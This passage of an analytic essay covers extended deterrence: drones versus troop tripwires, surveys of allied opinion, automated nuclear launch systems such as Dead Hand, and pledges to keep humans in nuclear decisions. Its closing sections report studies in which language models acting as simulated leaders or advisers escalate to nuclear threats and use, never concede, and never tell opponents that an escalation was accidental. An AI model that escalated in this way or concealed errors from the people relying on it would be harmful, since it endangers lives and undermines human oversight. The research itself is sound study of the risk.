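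Both sides can be right because they are talking about different attacks. For example, a small raid might be worth 4 to the attacker if the guarantor doesn't respond, but lose the attacker 6 if the guarantor sends crewed jets. To deter the raid, the guarantor has to be at least 40 per cent likely to send them. If it is only 30 per cent likely to risk its pilots, the attacker can expect to gain from the raid. Drones might inflict a loss of only 3, which raises the threshold to 57 per cent, but they deter the raid if the guarantor is 80 per cent likely to use them.

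Suppose that a full war with the guarantor would cost an invader five times what the territory is worth. The guarantee then needs about 17 per cent credibility to deter an invasion. In the earlier example, where V + R was 50, credibility was 10 per cent. If the deaths of the guarantor's soldiers would add 30 to R, credibility rises to 40 per cent and the invasion is deterred. Wrecked drones would add almost nothing to R, so credibility stays at about 10 per cent and the invasion goes ahead. But if the machines were good enough to halve the invader's chance of success, the threshold would fall to about 9 per cent, and 10 per cent credibility would be enough. Machines can therefore replace a tripwire if they fight well. These numbers are invented, and the last result depends on Russia believing that machines it has never fought would be that effective.

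An ally also has to consider who controls the machines. Blankenship and Lin-Greenberg thought a president would be less likely to withdraw drones than troops, but Ukraine's experience with Starshield suggests that a guarantor could disable a remotely operated force without withdrawing it. If the ally operates the machines itself, it avoids that danger, but then their presence is no evidence of the guarantor's willingness to fight. Gent also told Ruitenberg that NATO members still disagree about letting sensors trigger weapons automatically, which is the problem Oktenli raised.

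Keeping soldiers at the front also puts them at risk. In *Visibility, Vulnerability, and First-Mover Incentives* (2026), Erik Stijnman, a Dutch army officer writing for the Clingendael Institute, argues that drones, constant surveillance and fast targeting have made NATO's troops in the Baltic states easy to find and kill. Russia could exploit this more readily than NATO, since a defensive alliance is unlikely to fire first. He thinks even the planned brigades of 3,000 to 5,000 soldiers would be too small to stop a quick seizure of territory. He recommends dispersed systems that are hard to detect, along with a "limited but credible human presence". That seems sensible, but he does not say how small the presence could be and still be credible, which is what NATO most needs to know.

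### What allied publics think of the machines

A government that relied on an autonomous zone would need its voters to accept it. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports a January 2026 survey of 1,000 people in each of nine countries, including Britain, Finland, France, Germany, Italy and Spain. Respondents rated on a seven-point scale how appropriate they found six military uses of AI, ranging from satellite image analysis to a defence system that finds and destroys enemy units without human intervention.

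Support was higher for non-lethal uses and fell as the machines did more by themselves. The fully autonomous system, which most resembles NATO's zone, had the least support in all nine countries. Otherwise people were fairly permissive. Support was highest among people who expected AI to benefit society, and in Europe distrust of Russia went with greater support. Surprisingly, seeing AI as risky also went with greater support, perhaps because some people think their country needs a dangerous technology that its enemies will have.

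The sample leaves out Poland, the Baltic states, South Korea and Japan, where the question is most urgent. If distrust of Russia has the same effect in Estonia and Poland, people there may accept the zone more readily than Germans do, but surveys would be needed to confirm this.

In Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, Ondřej Rosendorf and three colleagues describe an experiment in the United States, Germany, Brazil and China that tested whether such opinions change with the circumstances. Information about the risk of hitting the wrong target affected opinion similarly in all four countries. Whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state made no significant difference. For NATO, this suggests that evidence of accuracy would win more support than reminders of the threat from Russia, though the experiment did not present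 the weapons as part of an alliance's defence.

Accepting a weapon is also different from trusting the country that supplies it. In an ECFR poll of 15 European countries in May 2026, an average of 11 per cent of people regarded the United States as an ally, half the figure of November 2024, according to Re: Russia's *A Quasi-existential Threat*. Kulaç's *Addressing the NATO Credibility Gap in the Baltics and the South Caucasus* reports that about a third of people in Estonia and Latvia expect no outside help in a security crisis.

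Better hardware would not address some of the reasons for this distrust. Webley-Brown and Sukin (2025), in *Divisions at Home, Broken Promises Abroad?*, ran an experiment in the United States, Australia, Britain, India and Israel. Signs of political dysfunction in Washington lowered people's confidence in American deterrence, but which party was in charge made little difference. An American drone squadron in Latvia would still depend on orders from a divided Washington.

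### Does doubt make allies want the bomb?

Failed reassurance could do great harm if it led allies to build nuclear weapons of their own. In a survey conducted between November 2023 and March 2024, 110 foreign-policy officials and experts from 16 European NATO members rated their support for their own country acquiring nuclear weapons, first in general and then in several imagined situations. The scale ran from 1 (strongly opposed) to 5 (strongly in favour).

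| Situation | Average support |
|---|---|
| No change | 1.88 |
| Their country doubles its defence spending | 2.06 |
| The US will defend it only if it spends more | 2.18 |
| The US refuses to defend it, or withdraws all its troops | 2.35 |

Unconditional abandonment increased support for nuclear weapons by about half a point, but most respondents remained opposed. A conditional threat did less harm, presumably because the ally could meet the condition. Nearly half of respondents said the alliance with the United States was the main reason their country was not seeking nuclear weapons.

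The sample was small, about seven people per country, and not representative. Respondents may also have exaggerated their interest in the bomb to discourage Washington from leaving. But they answered before the United States cut off intelligence to Ukraine and threatened to leave NATO, so support may well be higher now. In a similar South Korean survey published in 2024, 53 per cent of the elites questioned opposed nuclear weapons, but a majority favoured them if an "America First" policy that disparaged allies returned to the White House.

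The public is sometimes keener than the experts on a national nuclear weapons programme. The National Interest's *Will Russia's War on Ukraine Lead to Nuclear Proliferation in Europe?* reports polling in which 66 per cent of Poles supported one, as did 51 per cent of Estonians, 45 per cent of Romanians, 40 per cent of Latvians and 38 per cent of Lithuanians. Lithuania had the lowest public support of the five, yet it was the only one of the 16 countries where the experts' average reached neutral, though this may be chance because there were so few experts.

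Doubt can also push people in less dangerous directions. In late October 2024, just before the American election, 2,973 people in Britain, Germany and Sweden took part in an experiment. Some read that Trump was likely to win and had threatened not to defend allies, while others read that Kamala Harris was likely to win and had promised to defend them. The first group was more willing to raise defence spending and more interested in national self-reliance, but less willing to keep cooperating through NATO.

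The 2.35 figure for abandonment is the important one for machines, because replacing soldiers with drones begins with withdrawing the soldiers. The survey did not offer respondents anything in return for the withdrawal, so drones might cancel the effect or make no difference.

### An experiment on replacing soldiers

None of the studies discussed here asked allies whether an uncrewed force would reassure them as much as a crewed one. Blankenship and Lin-Greenberg's expert surveys, Sukin and Lanoszka's experiment and the survey on nuclear weapons all concerned troops, statements or sanctions, so applying their findings to drones is inference. Musgrave and Ward tested how Americans would react to attacks on soldiers. Zegart's study and the war games covered drones, but they dealt with coercion and escalation. Jungherr and Rosendorf asked whether military AI was acceptable.

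A fairly simple experiment could test whether people in an allied country are reassured by the presence of soldiers, by a force's strength, or by both. Researchers would tell them that the United States planned to station a force there, and randomly vary whether it was crewed or uncrewed and whether it could stop an attack or only delay it. The description would have to state the force's strength explicitly, because people may otherwise assume that soldiers fight better than robots, or the reverse.

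Respondents would then say whether the United States would use this force on the first day of an attack, and whether it would join the war if the enemy destroyed the force. Most surveys combine these questions. If Blankenship and Lin-Greenberg are right, the uncrewed force should do better on the first question, and if Schelling is right, it should do worse on the second. If confidence depends on a force's strength and not on whether it has a crew, machines can replace soldiers without much loss of confidence. Researchers should also ask about fear of escalation and support for nuclear weapons, and include a group told only that American troops were leaving.

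The experiment would need about 1,570 people on each side of a comparison to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of five percentage points. Each respondent counts towards both comparisons, so about 3,140 people per country would be enough for the four kinds of force, plus about 1,570 for the withdrawal group. Testing whether crews matter more when the force is weak, which is what the tripwire theory actually claims, would take roughly four times as many people to detect a difference of the same size.

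Defence officials should answer the same questions, because they differ from the public and have more influence. Another version could vary whether Americans or the host country operated the machines. South Korea would be a good place for it, because it has American troops and plans to use its own drones against the North. A matching survey would need to ask Americans about losing the force, since an ally could find the drones reassuring but be wrong about what Washington would do if they were lost.

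## Automated nuclear threats and the problem of belief

A tripwire makes it harder for a president to stay out of a war. Schelling saw this as one case of a general method. If carrying out a threat would be so damaging that nobody would choose to do it, the threatener can make it believable by giving up some of the choice. His best-known example is the game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who throws the steering wheel out of the window can no longer swerve, so the other driver must swerve to avoid a crash.

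States with nuclear weapons struggle to make believable nuclear threats against one another, because carrying one out would be close to suicide. Schelling's answer was "the threat that leaves something to chance". A government that would never choose a nuclear war can still take steps that make one more likely, such as putting its missiles on high alert, letting officers in the field fire them, or issuing a public ultimatum that would be humiliating to abandon. But in each case a person must still decide to fire, and might refuse. Dan Reiter, one of the sceptics about tripwires, has pointed out that a machine would not hesitate, because "a computer is untroubled if an action is genocidal or suicidal".

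In the simple model, a guarantor fights if V + R > D. An automated system would launch without making that comparison, so the damage to the guarantor's homeland would no longer make the threat less believable. The threat would be as believable as the claim that the system exists, is switched on and works.

### What the Soviet Dead Hand automated

The Soviet Union built the best-known system of this kind, Perimeter, usually called Dead Hand. It entered service in 1985 and may still exist in some form. It was meant to ensure retaliation even if an American first strike killed the Soviet leadership.

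Once activated, Dead Hand used radiation, seismic and air pressure sensors to watch for a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it detected one, it checked whether it could still communicate with the leadership. If it couldn't, it passed the authority to launch to officers in a protected bunker. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Strangelove redux* (2019), three officers were then to fire small command rockets, which would fly across the country and launch the remaining Soviet missiles.

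Dead Hand therefore automated the transfer of authority and left the launch to people. The officers could have refused, but with their country under nuclear attack and their leaders apparently dead, they would have had little left to protect by refusing. The system was meant to ensure that the Soviet Union would still be able to retaliate for its own destruction, which few people doubted it would want to do. With a guarantor, the doubt is about willingness, since the United States would be able to retaliate for an attack on Estonia but might not want to.

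The Soviet government also kept Dead Hand secret, and the American analyst Bruce Blair described it publicly only in 1993. In the film *Dr. Strangelove*, the title character says a doomsday machine loses its whole point if nobody knows about it. But veterans of the Soviet programme later gave a reason for the system that did not depend on publicity. Leaders who knew that retaliation was assured could wait to see whether a warning was real, instead of firing at once for fear of losing their chance to retaliate.

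They had good reason to wait. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported that the United States had launched several missiles. According to War on the Rocks, the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a malfunction because the system showed suspiciously few missiles and radar had not picked them up. Dead Hand would not have acted on that alarm, since it needed signs of an actual explosion. An automated system that fired on warning alone would have had no duty officer to stop it.

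In 2019 two American analysts, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, proposed a Dead Hand for the United States, because new missiles might leave a president too little time to respond. *On the Precipice* (Hays 2026) describes a basic rule of American nuclear command, that the weapons must always work when the president orders their use and must never be used otherwise. Automation makes it more certain that the weapons will work when ordered, but the proposal conflicts with the second part of the rule because automation also makes use without an order more likely.

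### Three surveys about an invasion of Estonia

Dead Hand was meant for retaliation, but an aggressor could use automation too. In *Delegating Destruction*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) used two surveys of the British public and one of members of Parliament to test how they would react if Russia did so. Britain was a sensible choice because it has its own nuclear weapons and leads the NATO force stationed in Estonia.

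The scenario was set in 2030, five years after the end of the war in Ukraine. Russia, still under Vladimir Putin, had invaded Estonia. Putin publicly threatened to fire at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries at the first sign that NATO was using missiles or strike aircraft against Russian troops in Estonia. In one version Putin kept the final decision, while in the other he announced that Russia's AI would launch automatically if its early-warning systems detected NATO missiles or strike aircraft. In both versions, British and American intelligence had confirmed the order, and in the automated version the system was switched on.

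Participants estimated the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed this line. They also rated how strongly they supported crossing it, which measured their willingness to yield.

The first survey told people outright whether Putin or a computer would make the final decision. Schwartz and Horowitz thought this might exaggerate the difference, so they left those sentences out of the later surveys. In the public surveys, each person read one version. Because few MPs took part, each MP read both, in random order.

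| Sample | Belief that Russia would fire | Willingness to yield | Belief that Russia might fire by accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 members of the public, September 2023 | 12.3 points higher with automation | Higher | 13 points higher |
| About 1,060 members of the public, February 2024 | Higher | No significant difference | Higher |
| 117 MPs, October 2024 | No significant difference | Higher: support for crossing the line fell 9 points | No significant difference |

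In the first survey, 20 per cent of people strongly opposed crossing the line when the threat was automated, compared with 10.9 per cent when Putin kept control. Even so, between 42 and 47 per cent supported crossing it, depending on the version.

The theory was that automation would make people believe the threat, and that belief would make them yield. Only the first survey supports both steps. In the second, people found the automated threat more believable but were not significantly more willing to yield. The MPs put the chance of a Russian launch at about 39 per cent whether or not the threat was automated, yet were less willing to defy the automated threat.

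Schwartz and Horowitz suggest two explanations for the MPs' answers. MPs may have been less sure of their estimate when a computer was involved, because nobody can bargain with one, and so backed away from the worst outcome. Or they may have thought an unprecedented machine would give them a better excuse to offer voters. Both are plausible, but the surveys tested neither. The nine-point difference also amounts to only about ten or eleven of the 117 MPs. Some may have guessed from reading both versions that they were supposed to answer differently, although earlier research found that this rarely distorts such experiments much.

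Automating a nuclear threat provoked less backlash against the threatener than Schwartz and Horowitz had predicted. They expected automation to make the public see Russia as more threatening, favour more military spending and oppose nuclear disarmament more strongly. It had no significant effect on any of these, probably because any explicit nuclear threat had already moved opinion about as far as it would go. Explicit nuclear threats, automated or not, did have these effects compared with a vague warning that did not mention nuclear weapons. The backlash therefore seems to come from making a nuclear threat at all, and automating the threat adds little. The survey of MPs did not include these questions.

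### How an attacker could keep the guarantor out

The danger for an ally is that an attacker could use such a machine to keep the guarantor out of the war. Suppose the guarantor's V + R is 50. It expects to lose 20 in a conventional war over the ally, and another 100 if its homeland suffers a nuclear strike. If it sees a 25 per cent chance of that strike, D is 45, so it fights. If automation raises the chance by 12 percentage points, D becomes 57, and it stays out.

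An effect of this size changes the guarantor's decision only when the guarantor was close to undecided. If V + R were 70, the guarantor would fight either way. Schwartz and Horowitz's *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (2026), an article about the surveys, likewise calls the changes meaningful but modest.

Timing is also a problem for the attacker. The threat in the surveys works best if NATO has not yet begun to fight, but NATO already has troops in Estonia. If those troops fired missiles at the invaders within the first hour, a system that was already switched on would start a nuclear war over Russia's own invasion. If Russia waited until the fighting had begun to switch it on, NATO would already be doing what the threat was meant to prevent. Russia would then have to demand that NATO stop, and governments usually find it harder to stop something publicly than not to start it. Soldiers at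 the front might therefore help counter an automated threat even if their deaths would not bring in reinforcements.

Russia could avoid this problem by tolerating fighting inside Estonia and threatening to launch only if NATO struck Russian territory or sent large reinforcements. British soldiers could then be fighting alongside Estonia's without help from the forces needed to win.

### What an automatic guarantee would commit the guarantor to

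In principle, a guarantor could use the same method to protect an ally. The United States could announce that its computers would launch a nuclear weapon if Russia invaded Estonia. De Gaulle's doubt would no longer apply, because no president would have to decide whether to launch. If everyone believed the announcement, it could provide even the 95 per cent credibility that Healey thought allies needed.

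The guarantor would then be bound to every false alarm. Suppose the system mistook something else for an invasion of a given ally only once in 1,000 years. Over 30 years, the chance of a mistaken launch on behalf of one ally would be about 3 per cent. But the United States has 31 allies in NATO, along with Japan, South Korea and Australia. If errors were independent, the chance of at least one mistaken launch on behalf of these 34 countries would be

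1 − 0.999^(34 × 30),

or about 64 per cent. Switching the system on only during crises would lower this figure, but false alarms are also most likely then.

Automation would also worsen entrapment, the risk of being drawn into a war an ally started, because the guarantor could no longer refuse to fight. If South Korea struck the North because of a false alarm and the North fired back, sensors would record an attack on an ally. A programmer could exclude wars the ally had begun, but governments can argue for years about who began a war. An enemy could also exploit the exclusion by staging an attack on itself, as Germany did at Gleiwitz in 1939 to justify invading Poland.

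Choosing the trigger would be just as hard. If the trigger were any missile landing on Polish soil, the three that came down in November would have started a nuclear war. If it were a full invasion, the machine would do nothing about smaller attacks.

The United States could let the president cancel an automated launch. This would remove much of the danger but also most of the benefit, because the president would again compare V + R with D, and Russia would know it. Automation makes the threat more credible to the extent that it removes the chance to correct a mistake.

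An ally might not want an automatic nuclear guarantee. Sukin and Lanoszka found that people in eastern Europe preferred American responses that carried less risk of escalation, and a machine that could start a nuclear war by mistake would frighten many of those it protected. Hays argues that visible, reliable American control over nuclear weapons reassures allies. If so, automating the guarantee to make the threat more believable would weaken that reassurance.

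### Why an opponent might not believe in the machine

In Schelling's game, the other driver can see the steering wheel fly out of the window, but nobody can see that a nuclear launch system has no human override. A government could test the software or launch an unarmed missile with it, but neither would show that officers could not stop a real launch. The government is very unlikely to publish the code, because an enemy might find a weakness in it.

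Leaders also have reason to bluff. If claiming that a nuclear response is automated frightens the enemy, a leader can make the claim falsely and avoid the danger of giving up control. Most leaders dislike giving up power over important decisions, so their opponents have good reason to suspect a bluff.

The surveys largely avoided this problem, since participants read that intelligence agencies had confirmed the system. But their answers suggest that many doubted it anyway. Anyone who fully accepted the scenario should have put the chance of a Russian launch close to 100 per cent, because the machine would fire automatically. The MPs put it at about 39 per cent, no higher than for a threat that Putin controlled himself. They may have expected him to override the machine or the machine to fail.

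A little algebra shows how far doubt weakens the threat. Let m be the chance that the machine is real and will work, and h the chance that the leader would fire if the decision were his own. The credibility of the threat is then

m + (1 − m)h.

Suppose h is 40 per cent. An m of only 20 per cent would then raise credibility by 12 points, about the effect in the first survey. Now suppose that 10 leaders in 100 would really automate in such a crisis and another 30 would falsely claim to. One claim in four would be true, and credibility would be 55 per cent. If all the other 90 bluffed, credibility would be only 46 per cent. A doubtful claim can therefore still raise credibility, but by less as more leaders bluff.

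Schwartz and Horowitz list circumstances that would make a leader's claim to have automated a nuclear threat easier to believe. The leader might be losing a war and have little left to lose, or run an authoritarian state and distrust his own officers. He might have staked his reputation on a public announcement, or have told the truth about automation before. Intercepted messages or spies might also confirm the claim. Most of these circumstances describe Russia better than the United States, so an automated threat might be more useful to an attacker than to the guarantor.

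They recommend that NATO play out automated threats in war games and decide beforehand how it would respond. They also recommend that governments announce penalties, such as economic sanctions, for any state caught building such a system, and make their own nuclear forces better able to survive a first strike. The last measure could reduce a government's temptation to automate out of fear for its own survival, but it would not deter a leader who automated in order to conquer a neighbour.

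### Pledges to keep humans in control

The main nuclear powers mostly say they will not automate the decision to launch. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France told a United Nations conference that they would keep humans in control of all actions "critical to informing and executing" a decision to use nuclear weapons. The American defence law for 2025 contains a policy statement that AI should not compromise the principle "requiring positive human actions" in carrying out a president's order. General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, which runs the country's nuclear forces, told the Senate in March 2025 that a human would remain "in the loop".

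China joined them in part on 16 November 2024, when Presidents Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Their statement is narrower than the 2022 pledge because it covers the decision but not the information behind it, and it is not legally binding. Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, call it a valuable first step.

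Two further understandings followed under President Trump. *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026) describes the results of Xi's visit to the White House in September 2026. In its account, China affirmed that "AI must be kept under human control". The United States, in its own account, announced regular talks on what it called "super intelligence" and a channel for reporting incidents. Neither arrangement includes verification or enforcement, so Lonergan treats them as confidence-building measures (voluntary steps to reduce misunderstanding) rather than arms control.

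The two presidents met again in Shenzhen in November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent then told CNBC that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to Lawder and Chiacu's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Taken literally, the agreement covers far more than nuclear weapons and conflicts with American policy on autonomous weapons. Neither government has explained how it will work, as Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

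Russia has made no comparable pledge, according to Schwartz and Horowitz, and North Korea's 2022 law calls for automatic retaliation. The pledges therefore don't cover Russia, the country in the Estonian scenario, or North Korea, the most direct threat to South Korea. They do make an automatic American guarantee very unlikely.

Schwartz and Horowitz want more nuclear powers to make a binding agreement and write it into their own laws. They concede that verifying compliance might be impossible, but think breaking a formal promise would harm a government more than breaking an informal one. Conditions for a new treaty are poor. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, expired in February 2026, and in May a conference to review the main treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons ended without agreement.

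*Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026), from Perry World House, a research centre that Horowitz directs, nevertheless suggests that AI may be one of the easier nuclear subjects to cooperate on. Governments already find it easy to disavow automated launch. Armed forces also adopt new technology slowly, so an agreement reached now could stay relevant for years. However, a promise not to automate launch is the easiest to make, and it covers a system that few governments want.

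### What a human in the loop may not see

Nuclear command and control consists of the people, procedures and systems that warn of an attack, help leaders decide and carry their orders to the forces. The phrase "human in the loop" has traditionally meant that people check what the warning systems report, deal with technical faults and make the launch decision, according to the Arms Control Association's *Beyond a Human "In the Loop"*. But governments have no agreed definition of it, as the same organization's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* points out. A president could make the final decision alone after software had chosen everything the president saw.

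Jack Shanahan, a retired air force general who ran Project Maven in its early years, argues in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (Shanahan, 2025) that AI must never authorize or carry out a nuclear launch. He sees clear value and little risk in using AI for warhead design, weapon safety and security, and scientific research. He acknowledges that it could also improve early warning and help verify arms agreements, but thinks the danger of speeding up nuclear decisions or reducing the human role in them probably outweighs those benefits.

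Shanahan worries most about AI outside the nuclear system. The US Air Force alone has more than 100 separate systems for nuclear command and communications, and many ordinary sensors and networks feed information into them. Targeting software might mistake a convoy of fuel trucks for missile launchers. An analyst might include the error in a report, other software might combine that report with routine radio traffic, and a president might then read that two sources pointed to preparations for an attack. This could happen without any AI in the nuclear system, and the president might not know that AI had played a part.

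People can catch such mistakes, but they tend to trust machines too much, especially when they are tired and hurried. If software gives a false warning in 1 per cent of crises and a sceptical officer catches nine out of ten, false warnings get through in 0.1 per cent of crises. If the officer trusts the software and catches only two out of ten, false warnings get through in 0.8 per cent of crises, eight times as many, even though an officer checks the warnings in both cases.

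Shanahan was especially wary of large language models. In 2025, he considered them too brittle, biased and opaque for intelligence analysis that supports nuclear decisions. He had similar doubts about AI agents, because listing everything an agent must not do is harder than giving it a task.

Official plans sound more ambitious than they have been in practice. Shanahan found no evidence that any nuclear power intended to put AI directly into its nuclear command systems or formal decision procedures. Yet when Cotton promised a human in the loop, he also said his command would use AI "to enable and accelerate human decision-making" and looked for ways to adopt it in nuclear systems. According to Scharre and Depp, the Pentagon has so far given such uses low priority. It has used AI to protect nuclear networks from hackers, but it is mainly interested in AI for planning, intelligence and office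 work.

Allies have a stake in knowing whether AI shaped the guarantor's warnings, because those warnings may be the reason it asks them to fight. Shanahan wants American leaders to require that any assessment used to prepare nuclear options state whether generative AI, such as language models, contributed to it. South Korean officials in the Nuclear Consultative Group would need the same disclosure to judge an American warning for themselves. They would need it before a crisis, because Shanahan expects there may be no time during one to ask how AI shaped the intelligence.

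## Language models as crisis advisers

A note that a language model helped write a warning is of little use to an ally that doesn't know how such models behave in a crisis. Researchers have begun to study this, mostly by giving models an invented crisis and recording what the models choose or recommend.

### How advice could change a decision

A president in a crisis can't read every intercepted message and satellite report. A language model could condense them into a page, and whatever it left out would play no part in the decision. It could also estimate what the enemy intended, or draft several responses and rank them, and a tired leader would probably pay most attention to the first few. None of this would break a pledge to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) counts seven of the nine nuclear-armed states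 as having made such a pledge in some form. The seven include Russia, so the paper's standard is looser than Schwartz and Horowitz's.

For an ally, the estimate of the enemy's intent may matter most. In the earlier example of an automated threat, the guarantor fights only if it puts the chance of a nuclear strike on its homeland below 30 per cent. If one adviser's estimate is 25 per cent and another's is 35, and nobody can show at the time which is right, whether the guarantor fights depends on which estimate the president reads.

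In *Computer says, “war”*, Erskine and Miller (2026) call it "imminent and inevitable" that AI will contribute directly to decisions on going to war. They note that in November 2024 Anthropic and Palantir agreed to supply the Claude models to American defence and intelligence agencies. That month Scale AI announced a version of Meta's Llama model for planning operations and studying an enemy's weaknesses. "Inevitable" is a strong word for a development that they also describe as speculative, but the companies are clearly selling products for this purpose.

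Erskine and Miller worry that leaders will mistake fluent text for careful judgment and defer to it. They argue that language models only predict the next likely symbol and do not seek the truth. Many researchers would dispute that description, but the danger doesn't depend on it. A model that reasons very well can still be wrong about what Kim Jong Un will do, and its reasoning would make the mistake more persuasive.

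International talks have done little about this danger because they have focused on AI in weapons. The plan that 61 states endorsed at a summit in Seoul in September 2024 is a partial exception. It lists miscalculation and a lower threshold for conflict among the risks of military AI.

### Twenty-one simulated crises

The first well-known tests date from 2024. Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues put language models in charge of invented countries. Most of the models escalated, often suddenly, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. Max Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a war game between the United States and China. The game had no nuclear options, and the models could be more aggressive than the experts. The models in both studies are long out of date.

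In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) ran a more elaborate simulation at King's College London. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. Each model played each of the others six times and a copy of itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. One country loosely resembled the United States around 1960 and had the better nuclear arsenal, while the other resembled the Soviet Union and had a much larger army.

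On every turn, each model assessed the situation, forecast its opponent's next move, announced what it intended to do and then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. Both sides moved at once. The models chose from 30 options, from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities. Payne gave each option a score between −95 and 1,000, but showed the models only the descriptions.

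The game also included accidents. When a model chose a nuclear signal or anything more severe, the software had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of replacing that action with one up to three steps higher. Only the side that had the accident knew about it. Accidents happened in 18 of the 21 games, yet no model told its opponent that an escalation was unintended, although the prompts asked it to consider doing so. Opponents treated the accidents as deliberate aggression. Both behaviours would be dangerous in Korea, where a guarantor might urgently need to explain that an ally had fired by mistake.

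### The alliance test

One of the seven crisis scenarios, the Alliance Leadership Test, concerned a guarantor's reputation. Each leader learned from the prompt that three allies were watching the dispute and would reconsider their security ties if the leader backed down, and that four other partners might defect to the rival. Payne reports three games of this scenario.

| Players | Highest level reached | Length | Result |
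|---|---|---|---|
| Claude and Gemini | Threat to destroy major cities (850) | 16 turns | Claude won |
| GPT-5.2 and Claude | Nuclear attack on a base in the enemy's homeland (575) | 19 turns | Claude won |
| GPT-5.2 and a copy of itself | Announcement that nuclear weapons were under consideration (125) | 40 turns, the limit | One side slightly ahead |

The same warning about allies led to a nuclear attack in one game and to 40 turns of caution in another. In the cautious game, one copy of GPT-5.2 slowly lost territory but still described its aim as protecting the alliance's credibility while "keeping nuclear thresholds distant". Three games are too few to show how any of these models usually behaves, but they suggest that the choice of model can matter more than the situation.

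The allies appeared only in the text of the prompt and could not object, offer help or come under attack, so the scenario tested a leader's concern for reputation and not the defence of an ally. Payne lists extended deterrence among the subjects for later work. The prompt also stated that allies would treat any retreat as weakness, which assumed an answer to the dispute over Press's work. In terms of the simple model, this made R large. A staff officer who typed a similar sentence into a real system would be making the same assumption for the president, perhaps without noticing.

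A second scenario, a standoff over a disputed territory, had a limit of 12 turns and included a warning that losing would weaken the leader's alliances. In one game, Claude was close to total victory on turn 11 and interpreted GPT-5.2's restraint as a sign of weakening resolve. GPT-5.2 then threatened to destroy Claude's cities and won.

### Why no model conceded anything

Eight of the 30 options involved giving something up, from a symbolic gesture to surrender. No model chose any of them in any game, though models that were losing sometimes became less aggressive. The mildest action they took, returning their forces to their pre-crisis positions, made up about 7 per cent of choices.

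Payne finds this "somewhat alarming", and suggests that training may have made concessions harder for the models than escalation. The game's rules are a simpler explanation. Each turn, the side that had escalated more gained territory in proportion to the gap, so conceding usually meant losing territory. A side that gained five points won. Nuclear attacks wore down both sides' armed forces, but civilian deaths did not lower either side's score. Real leaders face different incentives. President Kennedy ended the Cuban missile crisis partly by secretly agreeing to remove American missiles from Turkey, a NATO ally, but the game did not reward such bargains.

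The same rules probably inflate the figures for nuclear weapons. In 95 per cent of games, at least one side reached the level of limited nuclear use or higher. But the scale ranks threats against cities above limited use, so some of those games may have involved only threats. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once. In the other two games, according to the paper's main text, GPT-5.2 chose a less severe action and an accident escalated it to all-out war, although some footnotes describe all-out war as GPT-5.2's own choice.

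Deadlines seemed to change GPT-5.2's behavior greatly. It lost all four of its games against other models when there was no deadline, and won six of eight when there was one. Payne acknowledges that the scenarios with deadlines also differed in other ways, such as including a warning to a leader that defeat would mean the end of the regime. Even so, testing an adviser only on slow crises could be misleading, because allies may have to decide in minutes.

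Payne also concludes that escalation can speed up when both sides find each other's threats highly credible, but the games between copies of the same model do not show that credibility causes escalation. The main evidence is one game between two copies of Claude, which reached the nuclear level on turn 4 and ended on turn 7. Credibility was just as high between two copies of GPT-5.2, but their game lasted 40 turns. It was lowest between two copies of Gemini, which reached the nuclear level on the first turn.

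The idea is still plausible, since a leader who believes the enemy's threats has more reason to strike first. What the two sides find credible also matters. When there was no deadline, GPT-5.2's opponents firmly believed it would show restraint, and they took advantage of that.

### A benchmark of nuclear advice

Jensen and colleagues, who work at CSIS and Scale AI, told language models that they were advising on nuclear decisions and had to recommend one action from a list. Two specialists in international relations wrote 151 scenarios: 76 on escalation, and 25 each on arms control, on stopping another country's nuclear programme, and on whether to build nuclear weapons. The researchers varied the wording and the country receiving the advice, which produced 9,514 prompts. They gave each prompt five times to each of eight models and collected about 380,000 answers.

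In the escalation scenarios, the adviser could recommend avoiding escalation, threatening or using conventional force, or threatening or using nuclear weapons.

| Model | No escalation | Conventional threat or force | Nuclear threat | Nuclear use | Prompts on which all five answers matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 46% | 45% | 10% | 0% | 47% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 38% | 42% | 20% | 0.8% | 25% |
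| ERNIE 4.5 | 55% | 36% | 8% | 0.7% | 49% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 58% | 29% | 11% | 1.9% | 72% |
| GLM-4.7 | 32% | 45% | 22% | 1.0% | 31% |
| GPT-5.2 | 36% | 48% | 15% | under 0.01% | 47% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 40% | 50% | 9% | 0.7% | 36% |
| Qwen3 | 45% | 39% | 15% | 0.9% | 37% |

The models almost never recommended using nuclear weapons, but some readily recommended threatening to use them. Their answers were also inconsistent. On 24 per cent of the escalation prompts, the same model recommended a nuclear option in some of its five answers and a non-nuclear one in others. On 11 per cent, its answers included both a nuclear option and no escalation. A president who asked only once would not see this variation. Consistency does not guarantee restraint, since Gemini was the most consistent model and recommended nuclear use most often.

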